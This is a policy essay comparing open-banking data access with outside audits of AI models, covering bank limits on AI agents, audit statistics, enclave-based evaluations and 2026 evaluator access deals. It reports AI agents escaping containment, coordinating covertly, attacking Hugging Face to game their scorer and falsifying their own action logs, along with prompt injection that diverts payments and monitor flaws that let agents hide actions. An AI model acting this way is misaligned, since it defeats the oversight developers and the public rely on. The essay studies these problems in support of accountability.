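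By 5 August 2026 the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review (Hill, 2026, *CFPB Sends Open-Banking Rule Redo To White House*). *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) described the proposal's release as imminent. In October the proposal was still under review and its text was secret. The normal 90-day limit on reviews ran out in early November, but the White House can extend it. Once the CFPB publishes the proposal, the public can comment before any final rule. Lawyers expect the complete ban on fees to end, and Cooley refers to "limited fees" for aggregators.

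New York may act sooner. Two matching bills there would require banks to share data through an API, in line with much of the federal rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). They would ban fees, cover small businesses as well as consumers, and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. They would also apply to out-of-state banks that serve New Yorkers. Legislators introduced the bills in March 2026, and both were still in committee in October.

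### October 2026: banks and AI agents

While the rule was pending, AI agents emerged as a new kind of third party. In early September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse websites, fill in forms and make purchases for its user. Other companies released similar agents within weeks. Some customers gave their agent a bank username and password. The agent logged in as a scraper would, but it could click buttons on the page as well as copy it.

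The banks responded quickly. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents operate customers' accounts. He gave Muse and a start-up's agent, Instinct, as examples. Several other institutions announced limits the same week.

| Institution | What it did about outside AI agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Bars them from logging in with a customer's password | Reading data through providers such as Plaid |
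| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Plans connections for reading data but not moving money |
| Citigroup | Bars them from logging in or making transactions | Limited reading through certain open-banking providers |
| Bank of America | Limits access to deposits while it works out who is liable | Works with agent providers on human approval of payments |
| Wells Fargo | No general ban; new terms put the risk on the customer | Use of agents, unless the bank decides to block one |

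Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, are an example of a contract written by one side. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that the bank may treat an AI tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the agreement also disclaims any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan has written a similar clause into its terms for January 2027. It will treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything the agent does, even though it forbids that access.

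Courts may not enforce these clauses. Federal rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic payments, but it is unclear whether a payment counts as unauthorized if an agent made it because it misunderstood its instructions. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect the agents to test consumer protection law. Meta offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for losses and other problems, which would cover little of the loss if an agent emptied a savings account.

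The banks have a strong security case against shared passwords. An agent with the customer's password can do anything the customer can, and it leaves no separate record of its actions. A fraudster can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads to trick it into sending money elsewhere. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, objected in an interview that neither the firm nor the client could control such an agent, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong (quoted in Digital Trends, *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*).

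The concern so far is risk, since there is little evidence of actual harm. Wurster said that Schwab was stopping major agents ten to twenty times a week, a tiny number for a large broker. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that press reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Banks would be negligent to wait for large losses before acting, but the figures do not show how often an agent would go wrong if given access.

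Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents away from deposits. An ordinary current account in the United States pays about 0.1% interest, while safe alternatives pay 3.3% or more. An idle $5,000 therefore earns about $5 a year instead of at least $165. Most people never get round to moving the money, but an agent could do it for them every day. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks themselves have made this argument to regulators, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. They can fairly say that cheap deposits fund loans, but the threat to those deposits comes from agents that work well.

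In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial technology company Wealth.com, argues that a human should approve every transfer because nobody can undo a wire. Lohrfink also argues that banks profit from the friction that keeps customers' money where it is. The banks are also building their own tools. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is developing a service called Smart Cash that moves customers' idle money, and Schwab has an in-house assistant named Charley.

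Plaid already supplies account data to ChatGPT, Claude, Muse and other assistants through APIs that the banks have approved, and it has not asked banks to accept passwords. These connections cannot move money. The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents* describes Plaid's plan to build a separate channel in which a customer would approve specific actions and the bank would know that an agent was involved. In the meantime, Plaid sells banks software that detects agents. Meta is working on a protocol called Poppy that agents would use to identify themselves to the companies they deal with.

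If such a channel works, it would address most of the banks' security objections but not their worries about deposits. Their response to it should therefore show which concern matters more to them. JPMorgan has given no date for letting agents connect directly, while Bank of America says it is working with agent providers on liability rules.

The missing federal rule explains only part of this. Even in full force, the 2024 rule would not have required banks to let anyone log in with a customer's password, and it left payments to other laws. European law gives licensed firms the right to start payments through a bank's API. American fintechs have no such right, so an agent company depends on what each bank offers.

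Leaving the matter to contract has some advantages at this stage. The banks announced their limits within about six weeks of Muse's launch, whereas the CFPB took fourteen years to turn Section 1033 into a rule that a court then froze. Banks can also try different policies, and a customer who wants to use an agent can take the risk at Wells Fargo. The National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But customers and agent companies had no formal say in any of these terms, and no public body has had to decide whether the terms protect customers or deposits.

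The agent companies have largely had to work within this system. Dimon named Instinct as an agent that JPMorgan would keep out. Five weeks later, on 18 November, the start-up began connecting to its American users' bank accounts through Plaid, as PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant's Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026) reports. The connection is read-only.

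## How model weights and behaviour differ from account data

An app that reads a customer's balance through Plaid receives a copy of a figure that the bank already holds. If an outsider asks whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon, even the company that made the model may not know yet. Someone then has to find out by experimenting on the model, which the developer has strong reasons to guard.

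### Ownership, leaks and beneficiaries

A bank record describes a particular person, and open banking is based on that person's claim to the record. Section 1033 recognises this claim, although no working rule enforces the section. The claim also limits what data can be shared, because customers can give an app access only to their own accounts.

A chatbot's users may have a claim to their own conversations, but that gives them no claim to the model's weights, which the developer produces at great expense and protects as a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law also limits who may see some datasets, and that export controls may keep certain information from foreign nationals. A legislature that wants outsiders to examine a model therefore has to create that right itself and justify it by the public's interest in safety rather than by a customer's claim. Legislatures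 often do this, as when they give food inspectors access to restaurant kitchens.

A leaked bank record can seriously harm the person it describes, and a thief who breaks into an aggregator may take millions of records at once. But the bank can cancel a token, issue a new account number and refund stolen money. Nobody can do anything similar for a copied model. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and a leak of one of the best current models could do far more harm.

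The risk depends on the kind of access. Hurel and colleagues rated each kind against threats such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to plant hidden faults that affect every later user. They rated sending queries among the safest, though it still carries some risk. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated queries to train an imitation of OpenAI's models. The ratings come from workshops with experts, in a project that Google supported, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The ratings are a reasonable guide to where to be careful, but they don't show how often evaluators cause leaks.

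The two kinds of access also benefit different people. A customer who shares bank data gets a budgeting app or a cheaper loan, so millions of people have a reason to want access. An AI audit benefits the public broadly, including people who never use the model. If an audit stops a model from helping a poisoner, the people it saves will never know they were at risk. Business customers and insurers have some reason to ask for audits, but most individuals have little.

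This weakens the market route. American bank customers gave their passwords to the apps they wanted to use, and the banks then had to negotiate with aggregators that already had access to the accounts. No user can give an evaluator the password to an AI developer's servers. The nearest equivalent is an ordinary paid account, which gives only black-box access, and the developer's terms may forbid using it for evaluation. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the terms of nine AI providers and found that six restricted benchmarking, either outright or through clauses against competing products, which might also cover benchmarking.

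### Why behaviour has to be sampled

An app can learn a bank balance with one request. A second request returns the same figure unless money has moved, and the customer can check the figure against a statement. If the bank's API fails, the app gets an error message.

A model's behaviour appears only in response to an input. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. A harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 responses will probably not turn up in a few hundred tests.

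An auditor can calculate how many tests are enough. If p is the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour, the chance that n independent answers all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. To make that chance 95%, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers, it takes about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 10,000 queries, the chance is only 63%. The number of queries needed is roughly three divided by the behaviour's frequency, so a one-in-a-million behaviour needs about three million.

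By the same calculation, an auditor who finds no harmful answers in 30,000 can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. A service that gives 100 million answers a day could still give up to 10,000 harmful ones.

Asking 30,000 short questions costs little, although a person or program has to recognise the behaviour in the replies. Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits on commercial accounts may stop evaluators from collecting enough answers. Long tasks are harder to repeat that many times. If an AI agent works for an hour on each test, 30,000 tests take nearly three and a half years of running time, so the auditor has to pay to run many of them at once.

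The formula also assumes that the test questions resemble what real users ask. The rate depends on the questions as well as the model, so an auditor may learn little from 30,000 polite questions in English about how the model responds to a determined attacker writing in another language. An auditor who targets likely weak points can find a fault with far fewer queries, but cannot then calculate how often ordinary users would encounter it.

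If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more queries measures how often a behaviour occurs under test more precisely, but not how often it occurs in use. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a May 2026 meeting at the British security think tank, reports participants' view that this "evaluation awareness" makes evaluations less reliable. Participants suggested that auditors may need to see the model's raw reasoning and internal activity as well as its replies. A bank balance doesn't change because an inspector looks at it, although bank staff could falsify it.

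### What deeper access adds

The case for deeper access predates these worries. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated in 2024, when outside audits of the leading systems still relied mostly on black-box access. They argued that auditors cannot try every input, and that a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

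White-box access allows a more efficient search. With the weights, a program can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to move step by step towards an input that causes a failure. This may find a one-in-10,000 fault in far fewer attempts than the 30,000 of a blind search. But Casper and colleagues reviewed other people's techniques and did not measure how much each level of access helps an auditor.

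In a 2025 experiment that came closer to a real audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search a language model for a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found it, while the team limited to an API did not. This result supports deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, and one team's failure is weak evidence of what auditors can find through an API.

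Goyal and colleagues have since tested the question more systematically, in experiments published in November 2026 that varied an auditor's model access, data and computing power together. The auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the model's numerical scores or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

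| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect when a chatbot's reply is a lie | Four open-weight language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

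On the first task, a fairness audit, data and computing power mattered more than access. More queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's predictions alone gave an accurate estimate, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

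The second task tested whether an auditor could catch a developer giving false answers. The researchers made each false answer by using the model's response to a similar input that produced the opposite prediction. They scored the probe by how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the model's predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. On average, access to the model's numerical score raised the result by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model and larger probes rarely helped, so neither could replace access in this task.

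On the third task, data could partly replace access. The researchers used transcripts in which a language model, instructed to deceive, gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Access to one hidden layer raised the same kind of score by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With the reply text alone, scores across the four models ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. On Mistral's model, extra data could make up for the missing layers.

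Those high scores did not carry over well to other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. On one kind, where a model changed its usual answer under pressure from a harmful request, the probe did no better than chance for two models. More data often made these results worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds of lie, probably because the probe had learned details peculiar to its training examples. An auditor looking for a new form of deception should therefore not expect access to hidden layers to be enough to detect it.

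The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny compared with a frontier model, and the third task covers one audit goal on benchmark data. A better probe might also achieve more with the same resources. A regulator therefore cannot use these experiments to calculate exactly how far other resources make up for less access, but they do show that a rule specifying only the level of access omits much of what determines whether an audit works. A fairness auditor might gain more from a larger query allowance than from access to hidden layers, while an auditor who suspects the developer of faking answers needs access to the model's internals.

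### Access without a copy of the weights

The simplest safeguard is to have the auditor work at the developer's offices, or on a computer that the developer supplies and monitors. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean rooms" used in company mergers, where a restricted team can study confidential files in isolation. Charnock and colleagues add background checks, escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically. These measures take up the time of the developer's staff, few of whom may have experience with such work. They also let the company watch the auditor that is judging it, and the auditor is usually bound by a confidentiality agreement that can lead to disputes over what can be published.

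Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors analyse a model remotely. Once the developer has built the interface, many auditors can use it, but the developer has to control what information it releases. Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor who receives word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

Both methods usually let the developer see the auditor's questions. Evaluators need to keep these secret because a model that has trained on them will score too well. The questions can enter the training data by accident, through stored conversations, or because the developer cheats. Open banking doesn't have this problem, because an app's request for a balance contains nothing the bank shouldn't know.

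*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect both the developer and the evaluator. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the contents. One side rents the machine and starts it with software that both have agreed on. The chip then signs a hash, a short code that is calculated from the software and changes if the software does. Both sides check the hash before sending anything. The developer uploads the weights, the evaluator uploads the questions, and each approves the program that will run. The machine runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

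An earlier trial had shown that the basic procedure worked. Anthropic supplied the model and the UK AI Security Institute supplied the test, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The model was GPT-2, an old model that anyone could download, and the test was a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. The evaluation took less than two hours.

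The 2026 pilot used real confidential material. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. The work people did to agree contracts and review code was a larger burden.

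The pilot still required trust in Google. Part of the software that runs Gemini is proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too long, so AVERI accepted code that it could not fully inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Google employees wrote much of the paper, and they describe these gaps openly. The test also ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many machines working together. The pilot made black-box testing more private, but AVERI still graded only the model's answers.

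### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

A bank answers an app's request with data from the accounts it runs, so the app gets the right balance. But the model an auditor tests in March may not be the one customers use in June, because the company can change the weights, standing instructions, safety filters or rules for routing requests while keeping the same product name.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

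Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine providers they studied published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and only for some of the results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one tested. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models over 19 months. One researcher scored the providers from public documents and ordinary API access, so the findings show what outsiders can check but not what records the companies keep.

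OpenAI attached a code to some replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt, with the same settings, to six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code for any name accounted for at most 18.8% of its replies. Names that included a fixed date were only slightly more consistent. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, so many of the changes may have involved hardware and had no effect on the answers. But an auditor can't use such a code to prove that the model hasn't changed.

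A signed hash could do this if the developer ran its public service inside enclaves. The auditor would record the hash of the tested configuration, and anyone could later compare it with the hash of the configuration in use. This requires the developer's cooperation, suitable hardware and a system for managing the signing keys, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI. Some of the pieces are already commercially available. Microsoft's Azure runs a service that publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a hash and keeps older versions available.

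Even a harmless repair changes a model's hash, so someone has to decide which changes call for a new audit. Abraham and Bucknall propose full re-testing when a model's abilities or refusals shift beyond a set limit, updated documents when its answers drift, and a logged notice when the company changes a component such as a filter. They offer their numerical limits only as examples, and a developer could tune its model to stay within any limits a regulator chose.

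Outsiders can also look for changes to a model without the developer's help, by sending the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers. This takes fewer resources, but it shows only how likely it is that the model has changed, and a developer that recognised the questions could keep those answers constant. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing checks either wrongly flag honest providers after permitted changes or miss models derived from the one claimed, and that loosening the test does not fix both problems.

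Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, the second of which includes a check on the deployed model. They estimate, very loosely, that such an audit would take months and cost $1 million or more. A first-level audit, which takes much of what the company says on trust, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year.

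### What carries over from open banking

Licensing would transfer well from banking to AI, because a body like the Financial Conduct Authority could vet evaluators once and spare each developer from repeating the work. The vetting would need to be stricter than it is for banking apps, since an evaluator with deep access could leak more than an app could. British banks must answer requests from licensed apps, but AI developers would have to answer licensed evaluators only if the law required it.

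Developers could also agree on a standard way for auditors to send queries, read internal activity or retrain a test copy of a model, which would save weeks of negotiation and make results easier to compare. The standard could not be as complete as a bank's list of the fields in a transaction record, which are known in advance, because nobody can list every question worth asking about a model that doesn't exist yet.

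Hurel and colleagues recommend temporary credentials and access logs, both already familiar to developers. The logs need a different design from a bank's, because a complete record of an evaluator's session would give the developer the test questions. The developer's log should show who connected and what left the system, while the questions stay with the evaluator or inside an enclave.

Open banking's liability rules only partly suit outside access to AI models. Its refund rules work because the loss is a sum of money that an insurer can cover. A contract can make an evaluator pay for carelessness, but a small non-profit could not compensate a developer for a stolen frontier model, and no payment would bring the copy back. Preventing theft therefore matters more than deciding who pays for it.

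Bank customers choose who can access their account data, but AI has no equivalent of customer consent. The closest is the developer's consent, and if developers can refuse, access is left to the market. A law that compels access therefore has to specify who gets access in every case.

Free, automated access doesn't suit AI models either, at least for deep audits. Banks' computers answer data requests without staff involvement, but deep access to a model takes engineers' time as well as computing power. Free access to account data was also meant to let in banks' rivals, whereas an AI developer's safeguards have to keep out rivals, among others.

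Black-box testing is the exception because short queries are cheap and easy to automate, so developers could give licensed evaluators a generous allowance. Brundage and colleagues treat API access with permissive limits as the minimum for an audit. Going by Goyal and colleagues' results, that access could be enough to measure a fairness gap, but it would not catch a developer that substituted false answers.

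## Outside review at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running escaped the environment meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and said the models had been running with reduced safeguards.

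California already required developers to report AI incidents, but only those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not qualify. OpenAI nevertheless agreed to let outside researchers examine what its agents had done.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. On 29 July the three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed publicly the day before: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed.

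The findings appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete in the permitted way. These agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful trials. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

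An ordinary customer could not have found this out. The researchers had access to the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

But they could work only with what OpenAI gave them. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the unreleased model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers as well. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message channel. From a random sample of messages, the researchers estimated that the final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that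 channel. The public account would have been much less detailed if OpenAI had kept to its original plan of a single two-day visit.

The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too much for three people to read, so the researchers left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents missed data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The researchers did not catch them lying but could not rule it out. Using another company's model might have reduced that risk, but it would have meant sending that model OpenAI's confidential records.

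OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some background on how it had trained the unreleased model. Readers' main protection was the researchers' statement on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this statement, but they would have noticed if the researchers had declined to make it.

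Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Better redaction rules would not remove this pressure, because developers would still be free to refuse outside review next time.

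The seven questions also left out much of what a regulator would want to know. The researchers did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the intrusion had spread or whether the planned repairs would work. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, although METR's July proposal had covered this. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and that it suggested experiments that remove parts of the data to see how they had influenced the behaviour.

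### September's pledges and the White House accord

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that they would also have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

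One company made a promise that might win it public trust, and its closest rival matched it almost at once. Supporters of a market-led regime hope the market will work this way. But neither company defined the terms of its promise, so the evaluators still had to negotiate what those terms meant.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month, in a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to AI companies and be protected from retaliation. A small evaluator can cite this shared list when a developer offers less, although the developer can still turn to another evaluator that will accept worse terms.

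The White House accord, the voluntary pledge that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed, followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the companies promised:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
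- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company itself decides what is intended, so a developer with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or single testing method, and that they will meet regularly to develop standards.

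President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. That statement doesn't commit them to anything, but it is unusual for companies to sign one like it while the government is declining to regulate them.

### Government testing on private terms

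The US government's testing of AI models also depends on the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of this work. In July 2025 its staff found two new security faults in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers first thought attackers could not use either fault. They then combined the faults with a technique for misleading the AI, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI chose to publicise this example, so it is not a fair sample of the centre's work, but it shows that government testers can find a serious problem without the power to compel access.

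The following spring, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to let the centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

The administration then drew up a new framework for voluntary reviews to support an executive order of 2 June. It briefed a handful of companies but told them it would not publish the framework. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". On 9 September a coalition of policy advocates asked the president to release the framework and develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

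Test questions need to stay secret, but it is harder to justify secrecy about who may examine a model, for how long, and what happens if the model does badly. A small developer that cannot see these terms is in much the same position as a small data aggregator that cannot see what Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan.

### October: the dispute over publication

Before the September pledges, OpenAI controlled the release of at least some outside findings. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had received sensitive information for that evaluation, including the model's raw reasoning, and had signed a confidentiality agreement.

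Even after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

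Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

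These replies don't resolve the main difficulty, which is that a description of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of why the model misbehaves. If the company alone decides what is confidential, it can remove that evidence without objecting to any conclusion. Evaluators have some protection if they can tell readers that material was removed, so the right to disclose redactions matters nearly as much as the right to publish.

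The fear of leaks has some basis. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with deep access to several developers would still be an attractive target.

Anthropic's position changed quickly. One person familiar with the talks said they had evolved by 8 October, before Reuters published its story. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams.

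Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic has also encouraged employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend).

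METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish on similar terms. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

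Starting with people whose discretion the company has already tested makes some sense. But a new evaluator has the least freedom to publish when it most needs the developer's goodwill to advance to the next level, so it may soften a report without anyone asking it to.

Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, was Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator. The September announcement drew attention because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses under a commercial partnership. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. It also reported that Faculty's evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. In October, however, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

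UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The working conditions are similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

Later in October, METR and Redwood published a summary of an earlier exercise that had stricter terms. Each had sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only under escort and on OpenAI's devices. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

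OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The exercise probably made OpenAI's systems safer, but it gave outsiders little basis for judging how safe they now are.

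### OpenAI's November terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI offered them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The access depended on what each assessment needed. The AI blogger thezvi collects the terms for each assessor in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

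| Assessor | Subject | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
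| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside the company |
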